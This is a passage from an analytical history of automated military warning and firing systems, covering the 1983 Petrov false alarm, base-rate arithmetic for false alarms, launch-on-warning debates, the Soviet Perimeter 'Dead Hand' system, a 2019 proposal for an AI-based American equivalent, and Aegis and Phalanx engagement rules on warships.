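Brown was confident that the safeguards would prevent any irreversible act, but he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead officers to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" once the posts knew that the data were wrong, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack during it. Five years later, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), testimony from GAO, Congress's audit office, still reported incompatible computers in the system.

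### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received a satellite report of one missile launched from the United States, and then of four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the reports false and waited for corroboration instead of passing them on as a real attack. None came, and Soviet forces did not respond.

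The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against the darkness of space. That night the sun, the satellite and some high clouds lined up so that reflected sunlight resembled rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union later checked such reports against a satellite in a different orbit, which viewed the same area from another angle. This helps identify reflections because reflected sunlight rarely reaches both satellites at once, but two infrared sensors can still share errors that would not affect a radar.

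### Why an accurate system gives mostly false alarms

Nearly all the alarms from even a very accurate warning system may be false, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sensors pick up 10,000 harmless events a year, such as test launches, fires and reflections, and misclassify one in a thousand as an attack. Suppose also that they detect 99.9% of real attacks, and that the chance of an attack in any year is 1%. The system would then raise about ten false alarms a year, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

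If a warning system checked 10,000 harmless events a year and mistook one in a thousand for an attack, it would give ten false alarms a year. If it also gave about one real alarm a century, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. Requiring a second, independent sensor with the same error rate to agree would cut false alarms a thousandfold, to about one a century, but an alarm would still be as likely to be false as real.

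| Arrangement | False alarms per year | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors | 0.01 | 50% |
| Two sensors, with 1% of each one's false alarms from a shared cause | 0.11 | 8% |

In the last row, shared errors are only 1% of each sensor's total errors, but they account for about nine in ten of the false alarms that pass both sensors.

An alarm is more likely to be real in a crisis. If the chance of an attack that day is 1%, rather than 1% for the whole year, an alarm from one sensor has about a 27% chance of being real, and an alarm from two independent sensors has more than a 99% chance. A military might therefore reasonably adopt launch on warning only when tension is high. But the calculation depends on the 1% estimate, and leaders in a crisis have no record to base it on. If fear makes them overestimate the chance of an attack,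 they will also overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

### The case for a faster response

Interest in launch on warning grew as missiles became accurate enough to destroy other missiles in their silos. If a country launched its missiles before the attack arrived, the enemy's warheads would fall on empty silos. Borning reports that half the warheads from a Minuteman III would land within 280 metres of the target, compared with 1,300 metres for the older Titan II, and Soviet missiles had improved about as much.

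Podvig describes two advantages that planners saw in launching on warning. An enemy who expected retaliation under any circumstances would be less likely to attack, and a country that could launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them would have less reason to strike first in a crisis. The possibility of a quick launch could be enough to serve both purposes. General Ellis of SAC told Congress that the option was useful because an enemy could never be certain that the United States would not use it. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that new MX missiles in old silos would be vulnerable "only if we ride out the attack", but they refused to say whether they intended to do so.

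Officials also feared having too little time to make any decision. The Soviet Union would have had 12 minutes or less to respond to the Pershing II missiles that NATO planned to base in Western Europe, and it threatened to adopt launch on warning in reply. In March 1983, its defence minister denied that it was doing so.

The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a more automatic system, to be switched on only if American submarines became vulnerable. If several infrared satellites detected a massive attack, the United States would launch about 50 Minuteman missiles. Planners would settle the response in advance, and the national leadership would decide only whether a massive attack was under way. The missiles could fly unarmed until a coded command armed them, so a false alarm need not end in nuclear explosions. Garwin calculated that noise producing a thousand random signals a minute would match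 one 20-digit code only about once in 190 billion years.

### Borning's objections

Borning, a computer scientist, accepted Garwin's arithmetic but thought it misleading, because a long code shows only that an order came from someone authorised to give it, not that the warning behind the order was true. Garwin's plan also relied on infrared sensors alone, without requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. Soviet radars could not have distinguished the 50 unarmed missiles from armed ones, and the Soviet Union might have retaliated before anyone could explain.

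Borning argued more broadly that testing has limits. Engineers gain confidence in a complex system by using it for a long time under real conditions, but the American and Soviet warning systems had never operated with both countries on high alert. Tests before use can check only the circumstances mentioned in the specification, and the specification for Thule did not mention the moon. Spare parts and extra checks help with component failures but add complexity, which causes other failures. Borning also cites an estimate that 20 to 50% of software corrections introduce a new error.

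He also argued that the two countries' forces made up a single system. Soviet intelligence could see American alert measures, which could cause a Soviet alert that American sensors would then detect. Coincidences could add to the alarm. One night during the Suez crisis of 1956, American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down and a Soviet fleet on the move. Together the reports looked like the start of a war, but the jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble and the fleet was on an exercise.

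Borning argued that adequate computer reliability was too doubtful to depend on, though he did not claim to prove that a computer error would cause a war. He agreed that the United States had come nowhere near launching in 1979 or 1980, because human judgement had played an essential part and the procedures had allowed enough time for it. Launch on warning, he argued, would take away that time. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* is stricter, arguing that the most critical nuclear command systems should use as little software as possible and exclude artificial intelligence, because engineers cannot give enough assurance of how such software will behave.

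Podvig argues that better equipment may not solve the problem either. The risk depends on how often the system gives a false alarm and how likely people are to believe it. If improvements make false alarms ten times rarer but also make each one a hundred times more likely to be believed, the risk rises tenfold. He opposed proposals to help Russia repair its warning network because operators who distrusted it were less likely to act on a false alarm. Brown, by contrast, feared that officers would ignore a real alarm. Podvig thinks a country can safely ignore one if its plans do not depend on warning. He proposed that both countries secretly keep their missiles off alert most of the time, so that neither could launch on a false alarm and no attacker could know when the other was unready.

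### Johnson's lawsuits

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, asked the courts to declare launch on warning unconstitutional. His complaint defined launch on warning as any set of procedures that allowed a retaliatory launch in response to an electronic warning, before anyone had conclusively confirmed that hostilities had begun. He argued that a launch on a false alarm would start a war, which only Congress may declare, and that the president would be giving a computer his own power to decide.

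A district judge dismissed the case in 1984 as a political question. At the appeal hearing, recorded in the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals' *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1985), the government's lawyer, John Penrose, declined to defend the policy's wisdom and argued that the issue was whether it belonged before a court. One judge put to him Johnson's theory that if a computer would decide to strike, then deciding to install the system was itself deciding to go to war. Penrose replied that Congress had approved any such system by paying for it. To test Johnson's case, a judge also asked whether the Constitution would have required the president to convene Congress before sending up fighters against approaching bombers in 1940. Penrose said it would not.

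Johnson's lawyer had difficulty with the more basic question of whether the capability existed. She first said that the complaint alleged it did, then agreed that it was still in development, and finally suggested amending the complaint. The appeals court upheld the dismissal because there was no evidence that the government had officially adopted the policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985). The ruling left open whether the policy would be lawful, and it made a challenge difficult because the evidence critics needed was in secret war plans.

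Johnson sued again, alleging that the Secretary of Defense was already operating such a capability. According to Borning, Johnson argued in the new complaint that the warning time was too short for a presidential decision, so the capability unlawfully passed the power to subordinates. This claim was stronger on the facts, because Hart and Goldwater's finding that only trained people could order any action in response to a warning was a better answer to the charge that a computer was in control than to the charge that those people might have to act before they could reach the president or check the computer's information.

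### How much Petrov's case proves

Many writers credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war in 1983 and cite his case as proof that a human should make the final decision. He used knowledge that the computer lacked. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellite system because it was still new. He later said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false.

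Petrov's one correct judgement is weak evidence of how often officers would judge correctly. One success in one trial is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Adding the alarms of 1960, 1979 and 3 and 6 June 1980 makes five successes in five trials, which raises the lower limit only to about 55%. Even this is too favourable, because the cases differed greatly. The American officers in June 1980 could see that their displays contradicted one another, while Petrov had a consistent report of missile launches from a system designed to detect them.

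All five alarms were also false, so an officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have had the same perfect record. The cases show that people can avoid a false firing, but they provide no evidence on whether people would fire in a real attack. Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles might have misled him if the United States had begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command centres.

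If Khromov's notes are right, a mistake by Petrov would have been less dangerous than people usually think. A report from him could have put Soviet forces on higher alert when relations with Washington were already very bad, weeks after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. It could not by itself have led to a launch order, because such an order required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov had time to wait for the radars, since the plan did not require anyone to launch before the first missiles landed.

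## Perimeter and retaliation after loss of command

If Soviet leaders waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, they might not live to give the order. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to send the order if they were dead or out of contact. Many writers call the whole system "Dead Hand", but some of the people who worked on it used the name only for an automatic trigger that would fire without human action. There is good evidence that Perimeter existed, but witnesses disagree about whether the automatic trigger ever entered service.

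### Kahn's Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined a device, buried deep underground, that could kill everyone on Earth. A computer would connect it to hundreds of sensors around the United States and set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded there. Nobody would have to give an order after the attack, so an enemy could not prevent retaliation by killing the president.

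Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the Doomsday Machine did well on most of these, but he rejected it because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed even once, the machine would kill far too many people, and no one could intervene.

Perimeter was less extreme, because it would launch an existing arsenal and its owners would switch it on only in a crisis. But Kahn's difficulty still applied. Making a retaliatory system harder to stop makes it a more reliable deterrent to an attack on the leadership, but also increases the damage it does if it acts by mistake.

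### Rockets that carry orders

Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers about their nuclear planning. One of them, Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the Strategic Rocket Forces' committee on science and technology, had calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale nuclear attack. An institute of the Rocket Forces estimated 10%. General Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the General Staff, told Hines that 10% of the arsenal would be enough to cause unacceptable damage. The planners therefore could not be sure they had a working deterrent.

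Communication was part of the problem. Only one military cable linked Moscow with the Far East, for example, so missiles could survive an attack but never receive the order to fire. Engineers developed the command rocket in response. It carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead, and broadcasts the launch order from space directly to the missiles below.

Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on strategic arms, said that design work on the command rockets began in the mid-1960s. Their silos could withstand 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for the silos of the missiles they were to launch. Hines concluded that the Soviet Union very probably had command rockets in service by the mid to late 1970s.

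Perimeter backed up an ordinary chain of command. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes the present form of that chain, in which a central post passes the leadership's decision to the missile, bomber and submarine forces.

### From activation to launch

The published accounts differ in detail but agree on the main steps:

- **Activation.** In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains that a "preliminary command" from the national leadership changes this. It also authorises a reserve command post to issue a launch order if further conditions hold.
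- **Signs of nuclear explosions.** Sensors look for light, ground shock, radiation and a sudden change in air pressure.
- **Loss of command.** The reserve post has to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. In practice its main evidence is that their communications have stopped.
- **Action by the crew.** Duty officers in an underground bunker launch the command rockets.
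- **Broadcast.** The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and transmit the order. Missiles in silos and on trucks then fire without any help from their local crews.

HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, which repeats Thompson's (2009) *Wired* account of Perimeter, describes a time limit. If the sensors detected an explosion but the line to the General Staff still worked, the system would wait, probably for between 15 minutes and an hour. If it detected no more signs of attack in that time, it would shut down, assuming someone was still alive to give orders. This is a sensible safeguard against retaliating for a single stray missile, but it works only if the line survives.

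Leaders might activate the system readily because, as Podvig points out, the preliminary command is not a launch order, so the threshold for sending it is "not prohibitively high". But once they send it, the system changes from fail-safe to fail-deadly, because a cut cable now helps to cause a launch instead of preventing one.

### The test of 13 November 1984

*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes an exercise of the whole chain. Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and he reports that US officials corroborated key details.

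The General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending what Blair calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the code that normally kept lower commands from launching missiles, and it allowed the station to act independently. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, an SS-20 missile fitted with a transmitter. When the rocket came within radio range of Kazakhstan, it relayed the order to an SS-18 intercontinental missile there, which left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

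American intelligence tracked the two missiles, which took off 40 minutes apart, and at first saw nothing unusual in them. The second launch is good evidence that a command rocket could fire a distant missile, but much weaker evidence about the trigger. No nuclear bomb exploded near Moscow that day, so the testers must have simulated the sensor signals or bypassed them, and Blair does not explain which. The launches would have looked the same to outside observers whether a sensor or an officer had started the sequence.

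### How much was automatic

Blair describes Perimeter as automatic except for "certain mechanical procedures", which a small team had to be present to carry out. Other accounts range from a fully automatic system to one in which a bunker crew decided whether to launch.

| Witness | How he knew | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Varfolomei Korobushin | Responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems | It exists, and nobody has to push a button, but it is off except in a crisis |
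| Vitalii Kataev | Central Committee adviser on strategic arms | Leaders remove a block, and sensors then launch the command rockets |
| Viktor Surikov | Says that he and his staff designed the sensor trigger | His superiors approved it, but the chief of the General Staff rejected it |
| Andrian Danilevich | General Staff officer from 1964 to 1990 | The military considered the idea and dropped it as too dangerous |
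| Valery Yarynich | Rocket Forces officer who worked on Perimeter | People in the bunker take the last step |
| Bruce Blair | Interviews with designers and operators | A small team acts, and the rest is automatic |
| David Hoffman | A journalist's interviews and documents | Duty officers launch the rockets if three conditions hold |

Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives the version now repeated most often, in which the three conditions are advance permission, seismic evidence of nuclear strikes and the loss of all communications. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* appears to follow it. Hoffman and Blair reported what insiders told them, so neither can settle a dispute among those insiders.

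Korobushin and Kataev were not independent witnesses, although their accounts seem to support each other. According to the interview record in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon, Korobushin gave his account in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. The interviewers tried to question people separately to avoid such contamination, but could not always do so. Korobushin was also replying to a question about an American directive on nuclear targeting, which had implied that Soviet leaders might be early targets. He answered that such targeting would have been futile because of the Dead Hand, and making that argument gave him some reason to describe the system at its most formidable.

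In Hines and colleagues' September 1993 record, Surikov states that Marshal Akhromeev rejected the design on Korobushin's recommendation, so the trigger "was never realized". If this is true, Korobushin advised against the device that he later told an American was operational. Surikov's claim is somewhat credible because designers seldom volunteer that the military rejected their work.

Danilevich's account is less clear than the table suggests. He first told Hines that a rocket would launch automatically after a massive strike, as he believed the American version did. When Hines objected that an American had to push a button, Danilevich agreed. A little later he said that the idea of an automatic launch had gone no further because it could cause an accidental war. A former colleague on the General Staff rated him above Korobushin on strategy but acknowledged Korobushin's technical knowledge,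 and whether a trigger existed is as much a technical question as a strategic one.

Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, do not resolve the conflict. Hines concluded only that the trigger had reached the design stage and possibly a prototype. Podvig has better evidence because he relies on Soviet documents as well as memories. According to him, officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have activated it during a "threatening period" and told the adversary. The idea did not win enough support among the leadership, and the command system never operated in that mode.

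The dates fit this reading. Surikov thought that Akhromeev rejected the trigger after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. The exercise that Blair describes took place two months later, and Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that Perimeter went on duty in 1985 with three officers in its bunker. Kataev's claim that something was working by the early 1980s is consistent with this, because Hines had asked him about the command rockets. The Soviet Union therefore most likely fielded the rockets, the sensors and a crew, and considered removing the crew but decided against it.

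Nobody outside the system knows how much freedom the crew had. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising Thompson's article, says that a single man made the decision, which would mean he had no colleague to question his judgement. The officers were a real safeguard if their orders allowed them to wait or refuse. They added little if they had to launch whenever their console showed that the conditions were met, much like the American duty officer who had to alert the bombers in June 1980.

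### Other events that could meet the conditions

The conditions describe what a successful attack on the leadership would look like from inside a bunker, but other events could look the same from there. Barrett examines this problem in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, using a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of events that could produce it.

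The top event in Barrett's tree is a Russian launch through Perimeter when the United States has not attacked. This requires Russia to have a working system, perceive a crisis and activate the system. The system must then receive false indications of an attack, and the operator must let the launch proceed. The lower branches show what could cause the false indications. A terrorist's nuclear bomb or a meteoroid near Moscow could resemble an American strike, and a cyberattack or technical accident could cut communications at about the same time. Barrett also includes an attack by another country, such as China, which might well target communications too.

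| Condition | Other ways to meet it |
|---|---|
| Leaders activate the system | A false missile warning, or an exercise that looks like preparation for war |
| Sensors detect a nuclear explosion | A terrorist bomb, a third country's attack, one missile launched by accident, or perhaps a meteor |
| Links to the General Staff go dead | A cyberattack, overloaded or faulty lines, or a conventional strike on a command post |
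| The crew launches the rockets | The officers believe what their console shows |

The meteor is the least worrying of these. Barrett cites an average of one asteroid explosion of 20 kilotons or more a year worldwide. If a sensor site registered any such explosion within 100 kilometres, an area of about 1/16,000 of the Earth's surface, it would register one about every 16,000 years. If the system were on for one month in every ten years, an explosion would register while it was on about once in two million years. Explosions of one kiloton or more are eight times as frequent, so the interval for them would be about 240,000 years. A meteor produces no nuclear radiation, so a rule that required a radiation reading would exclude it.

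A terrorist bomb is harder to exclude because it is a real nuclear explosion. In Barrett's illustrative scenario, terrorists set off one bomb near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis in which Russia has already activated Perimeter. The Moscow explosion triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official inside has felt the blast and sees that all the conditions hold. He has an hour in which he can launch, but he does not know about the Washington bomb and has no way to learn more.

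In that scenario, one explosion meets two conditions that look independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a misleading nuclear explosion near the bunker during a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and that the links are down for unrelated reasons 1% of the time. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be one in a million. But if half of such explosions also cut the links, the chance is 1/10,000 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 1 in 20,000, fifty times higher. A crew that rejected nine false indications in ten would reduce this to 1 in 200,000, but a crew that always followed the console would not reduce it at all.

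A crisis can also act as a common cause. It leads the government to activate the system, while heavy traffic overloads the lines and hostile intelligence services probe them. Suppose the system is on for 1% of all days, and long communication failures also occur on 1% of all days. If the two are independent, both happen on one day in 10,000, or about one day in 27 years. If failures instead occur on 20% of the days when the system is on, both happen on one day in 500, or about once every 16 months. On those days, the explosion would be the only firing condition not yet met. An engineer who measured the reliability of the lines in peacetime would not discover this connection.

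Keeping the system off except in a crisis only partly protects against false firing. When Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin replied that it was not switched on. This rules out nearly all earthquakes as triggers, because few happen during a crisis, but it does not protect against hazards that become more common in a crisis.

Podvig reports that Soviet designers required the chance of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. The limit did not cover a launch through Perimeter after a terrorist bomb, which would be authorised because the leaders had given their permission in advance.

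### The argument for a delayed response

Yarynich considered Perimeter a "self-deterrent" that restrained Soviet leaders more than American ones. By Korobushin's figures, radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first warhead landed. Ten minutes for the leaders to decide, 13 seconds for the order to reach the missiles and a minute for the missiles to get ready would leave less than three minutes. Without Perimeter, a leader who expected to lose the means of retaliation at the end of that time would have had a strong reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

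With Perimeter, a Soviet leader who received warning of an attack could wait. If the warning was false, nothing would happen, and if it was true, the command rockets would send the launch order after his death. Barrett, citing later work by Blair, reports that some consider this less dangerous than launch on warning. The argument is good provided that leaders trust the system enough to wait. Leaders who activated Perimeter but remained ready to launch on warning would have added a second route to accidental war without removing the first.

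The argument also does not require a fully automatic trigger. Most of the reassurance comes from the hardened rockets and the reserve post. If a crew would carry out its orders nine times in ten, automating its part would raise the chance of retaliation by at most ten percentage points, and it would remove the only check on a false indication. The Soviet leadership could also have decided not to retaliate for a single missile or explosion that it thought accidental. A bunker crew might decide the same, but an automatic trigger would hold back only if someone had written that exception into its firing rule.

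### Secrecy and recall

While Perimeter was secret, it could reassure Soviet generals but not deter an American attack on their leaders. Barrett notes that the title character of the film *Dr. Strangelove* makes the same objection to a secret doomsday machine. Under the rejected Soviet proposal, Moscow would have avoided this problem by announcing when the automatic mode was on. Yarynich, who wanted both countries to know more about each other's command systems, later wondered whether publicizing Perimeter might make it a deterrent against future enemies.

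Russian officials have since made some use of that possibility. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on duty. On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump, Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, advised him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, though he also called it non-existent, presumably in jest. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response to Medvedev's statements. Medvedev did not say whether the system has a crew, which is what an adversary would most need to know.

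Making the firing conditions public lets an enemy try to imitate or prevent them. Barrett worries more about accidental interference. If the United States disrupted Russian communications with a cyberattack or an electromagnetic pulse during a crisis, the crew might take the silence for the start of a nuclear strike. Even knowing that such weapons exist could lead the crew to interpret an ordinary breakdown that way. He suggests that the United States consider not developing electromagnetic pulse weapons that seem aimed at Russian command links.

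Calling off a launch would be very difficult. The General Staff would need a working link to tell the bunker it had survived, and the loss of that link is one of the conditions for launching. Once a command rocket is in flight, it transmits the launch order to missiles that fire without their crews, so persuading an officer not to turn a key would no longer help. Blair describes no signal that would cancel the order.

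### American predelegation and emergency rockets

The United States prepared for the loss of its leaders mainly by predelegation, or giving subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Blair calls this an American version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry" and more people able to order a launch. Like Perimeter's conditions, these circumstances included lost contact with the national authorities and signs of nuclear explosions on the country's own soil. Blair believed such arrangements had existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 he presumed they still did.

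Written instructions for military commanders can be as crude as a machine's firing conditions. According to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2012, U.S. instructions in force until 1968 called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even a conventional one. President Johnson approved changes that allowed a more limited response. The original instructions called for the same response regardless of who had attacked, and Perimeter's sensors have the same weakness because they can register an explosion but cannot identify who caused it.

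A general with predelegated authority may have his own staff, radar reports and other commanders to call, so he is better placed than a bunker crew to learn that an explosion was an accident. But giving several commanders this authority creates several places where a mistaken or disloyal person could start a war, while Perimeter concentrates that risk in one place.

The United States also had command rockets. The Emergency Rocket Communications System used Minuteman missiles carrying radio transmitters that could broadcast launch orders to American forces. An officer had to launch the rocket, and no sensor could trigger the launch. Danilevich said the Soviet Union built the same type of system after the Americans did. The United States retired its rockets in 1991. Today, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications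 (NC3) Operations* (2026), American deterrence depends on command authority and communications that can survive an attack.

### The 2019 proposal for an American Dead Hand

Two specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, doubted that survival would be enough. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), they wrote that the United States had designed its command system when missiles would have come from deep inside Soviet territory, leaving time to react. Faster and stealthier weapons were shortening that time. They proposed a system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions the president had made beforehand.

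Despite the name, the system Lowther and McGiffin proposed was close to the opposite of Perimeter. The Soviet system let leaders wait, and it acted only after nuclear explosions and the loss of command. Lowther and McGiffin wanted a system that could act within a shrinking warning time, so it would have to rely on sensor reports of an attack that had not yet landed. The argument that a Dead Hand relieves the pressure to launch on a false alarm therefore does not apply to their system.

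Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He strongly supported military AI but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Later American policy on human control has largely taken the same position. Other critics pointed out that the warning record contains no real nuclear attack for such a system to learn from. Developers can simulate any number of attacks, but a system that learned from simulations would depend on its designers' idea of what an attack looks like, as the radar at Thule did when it registered the rising moon as an attack.

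## Written engagement rules on warships

A warship's crew may have about a minute to respond to a missile, far less than a president would have in a nuclear crisis. But a mistake would probably destroy only one aircraft or ship, so navies have gone further than nuclear planners in letting computers fire. On American ships with the Aegis combat system, the crew write many of the firing rules in the months before they sail.

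### A computer that ranked threats

The Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) began as a study of how to extend SAGE to ships. *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*, a history by former project officer Boslaugh, describes the 15-page proposal that Commander Irvin McNally wrote in 1955. McNally wanted a shipboard computer that could follow 1,000 tracks at once (the Navy later cut this to 250) and label each one friendly, hostile or unidentified. The computer would rank the hostile and unidentified tracks by calculated threat and recommend a gun, missile system or fighter for the most dangerous. A radio link would give every equipped ship the same picture.

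McNally and his colleague Edward Svendsen intended the computer to take over repetitive plotting and leave the judgement to officers. Boslaugh writes that the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) "would not pull the firing key". The key was on separate equipment, where a controller received the most urgent targets from NTDS, loaded the launchers and fired.

In 1960, project officers proposed to merge the two, as Boslaugh recounts in *Moving the Firing Key to NTDS*. The merger would remove 7,000 pounds of equipment from the upper part of a ship, free two people at battle stations and save a few seconds on each target. A new program would calculate whether, when and where a missile could intercept a target, and would continuously check that the missile system was safe. A person still fired, but from an NTDS panel. Boslaugh repeats a legend that one veteran weapons engineer put in his retirement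 papers when he heard that the firing key was moving to NTDS. The engineer had some reason for concern, because once the computer that ranked the targets also monitored the launchers, letting it fire would require relatively little new equipment.

### Doctrine statements

Aegis, which the Navy first deployed in 1983, took that further step. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) traces the system to studies in the late 1960s of a more severe threat from anti-ship missiles. The main public account of how crews use it is *Army of None*, Scharre's book on autonomous weapons. Scharre visited the Navy's Aegis school in Virginia for the book and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch.

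A computer called Command and Decision controls the engagement by following doctrine statements, which are rules that the crew enter. Each statement has a set of conditions and a response. The conditions can include the track's identity, its range, speed and height, its bearing (its direction from the ship), and the sector in which the rule applies. The response sets how much the computer does once a track meets all of them. Scharre describes four settings:

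| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Selects the track, directs each step and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | Takes a positive action before the missile can launch |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the conditions | Watches, and can stop the engagement |

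Only Auto-Special is a supervised mode in the sense used here, although "Auto SM" sounds like one. A captain can apply different settings to different threats, for example Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. The crew can activate statements one at a time or as a whole package with one button.

*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, also describes crews entering doctrine by hand "to adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats.

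### One rule and three tracks

Suppose a captain activates the following rule, which is invented and much simpler than a real one. Fire automatically at any track that is not identified as friendly, is within 20 nautical miles, is flying faster than 350 knots and below 3,000 feet, and is approaching from the eastern sector, between bearings 045 and 135. Three tracks then appear:

| | Track A | Track B | Track C |
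|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Range | 13 miles | 18 miles | 15 miles |
| Speed | 600 knots | 420 knots | 400 knots |
| Height | 30 feet | 24,000 feet | 2,000 feet |
| Bearing | 090 | 070 | 100 |
| Response | Fire | Hold | Fire |
| Actual object | Cruise missile | Airliner | Friendly fighter |

The rule works as intended for the missile and the airliner, though only the height condition excludes the airliner. The fighter is flying home to an aircraft carrier on the far side of the ship. Normally its IFF transponder would answer the ship's coded signal, the computer would label the track friendly, and the rule would no longer apply. If the transponder breaks or the ship fails to process the reply, the track stays unknown and meets every condition.

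The sector condition gives the pilot little protection. An escort ship often stands between the carrier and the enemy, so friendly aircraft return from the same direction as enemy missiles.

The captain could change the firing conditions in three ways, none of which would repair the IFF. He could raise the minimum speed to 450 knots, which would spare the fighter but also let a slower missile through. He could require a track to be positively identified as hostile, but then the computer could not fire at a new missile until someone had labelled it hostile. He could also exclude a corridor for returning aircraft, but this would work only if the pilots stayed in it and no missile followed it.

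### Phalanx

If a missile gets past the ship's other defences, the last one is often Phalanx, a radar-directed 20-millimetre gun with six rotating barrels. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Aegis among the long-established weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions. In its automatic mode it works through a fixed sequence:

1. A search radar looks for moving objects near the ship.
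2. A tracking radar follows a suspicious object and measures its range, direction and speed.
3. The computer tests whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship.
4. If the object passes these tests, the gun fires.
5. The radar follows the outgoing rounds as well as the target, and the computer shifts the aim to close the gap between them.

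The test in the third step has to allow for objects that turn. An object 3,000 metres away on a course 5 degrees off a direct line to the gun would miss it by about 260 metres (3,000 × sin 5°) if it flew straight. A missile could easily correct that much, so the computer cannot consider only objects heading exactly at the ship.

The gun's effective range is roughly 1,500 metres. A missile at 600 knots covers about 309 metres a second, so it crosses that distance in just under five seconds. Later versions of the gun fire 75 rounds a second, or about 365 rounds in that time. Five seconds is too short for a person to usefully approve the shot after the missile has come within range.

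Phalanx does not check identification friend or foe (IFF), and it has no test for what kind of object it is tracking, who launched it, or what lies behind it in the line of fire. The crew have to make up for those missing checks by keeping friendly aircraft out of range or by preventing the gun from firing while they are within range.

### Objects that should not have been targets

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile towards the battleship USS Missouri. The Missouri released chaff, a decoy cloud of metallised fibres that reflects radar. According to the official account, the Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri but killed nobody. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot the missile down.

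Chaff drifts with the wind soon after launch, so it should fail any test for a fast-approaching object. Some people who know the incident well therefore doubt the official explanation, though they accept that the rounds came from the Jarrett. Either way, the Phalanx did not check whether a battleship was in its line of fire. The same omission had already led to an officer's death in October 1989. During an exercise, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone and fired at it again as it fell, and rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, where the officer was killed.

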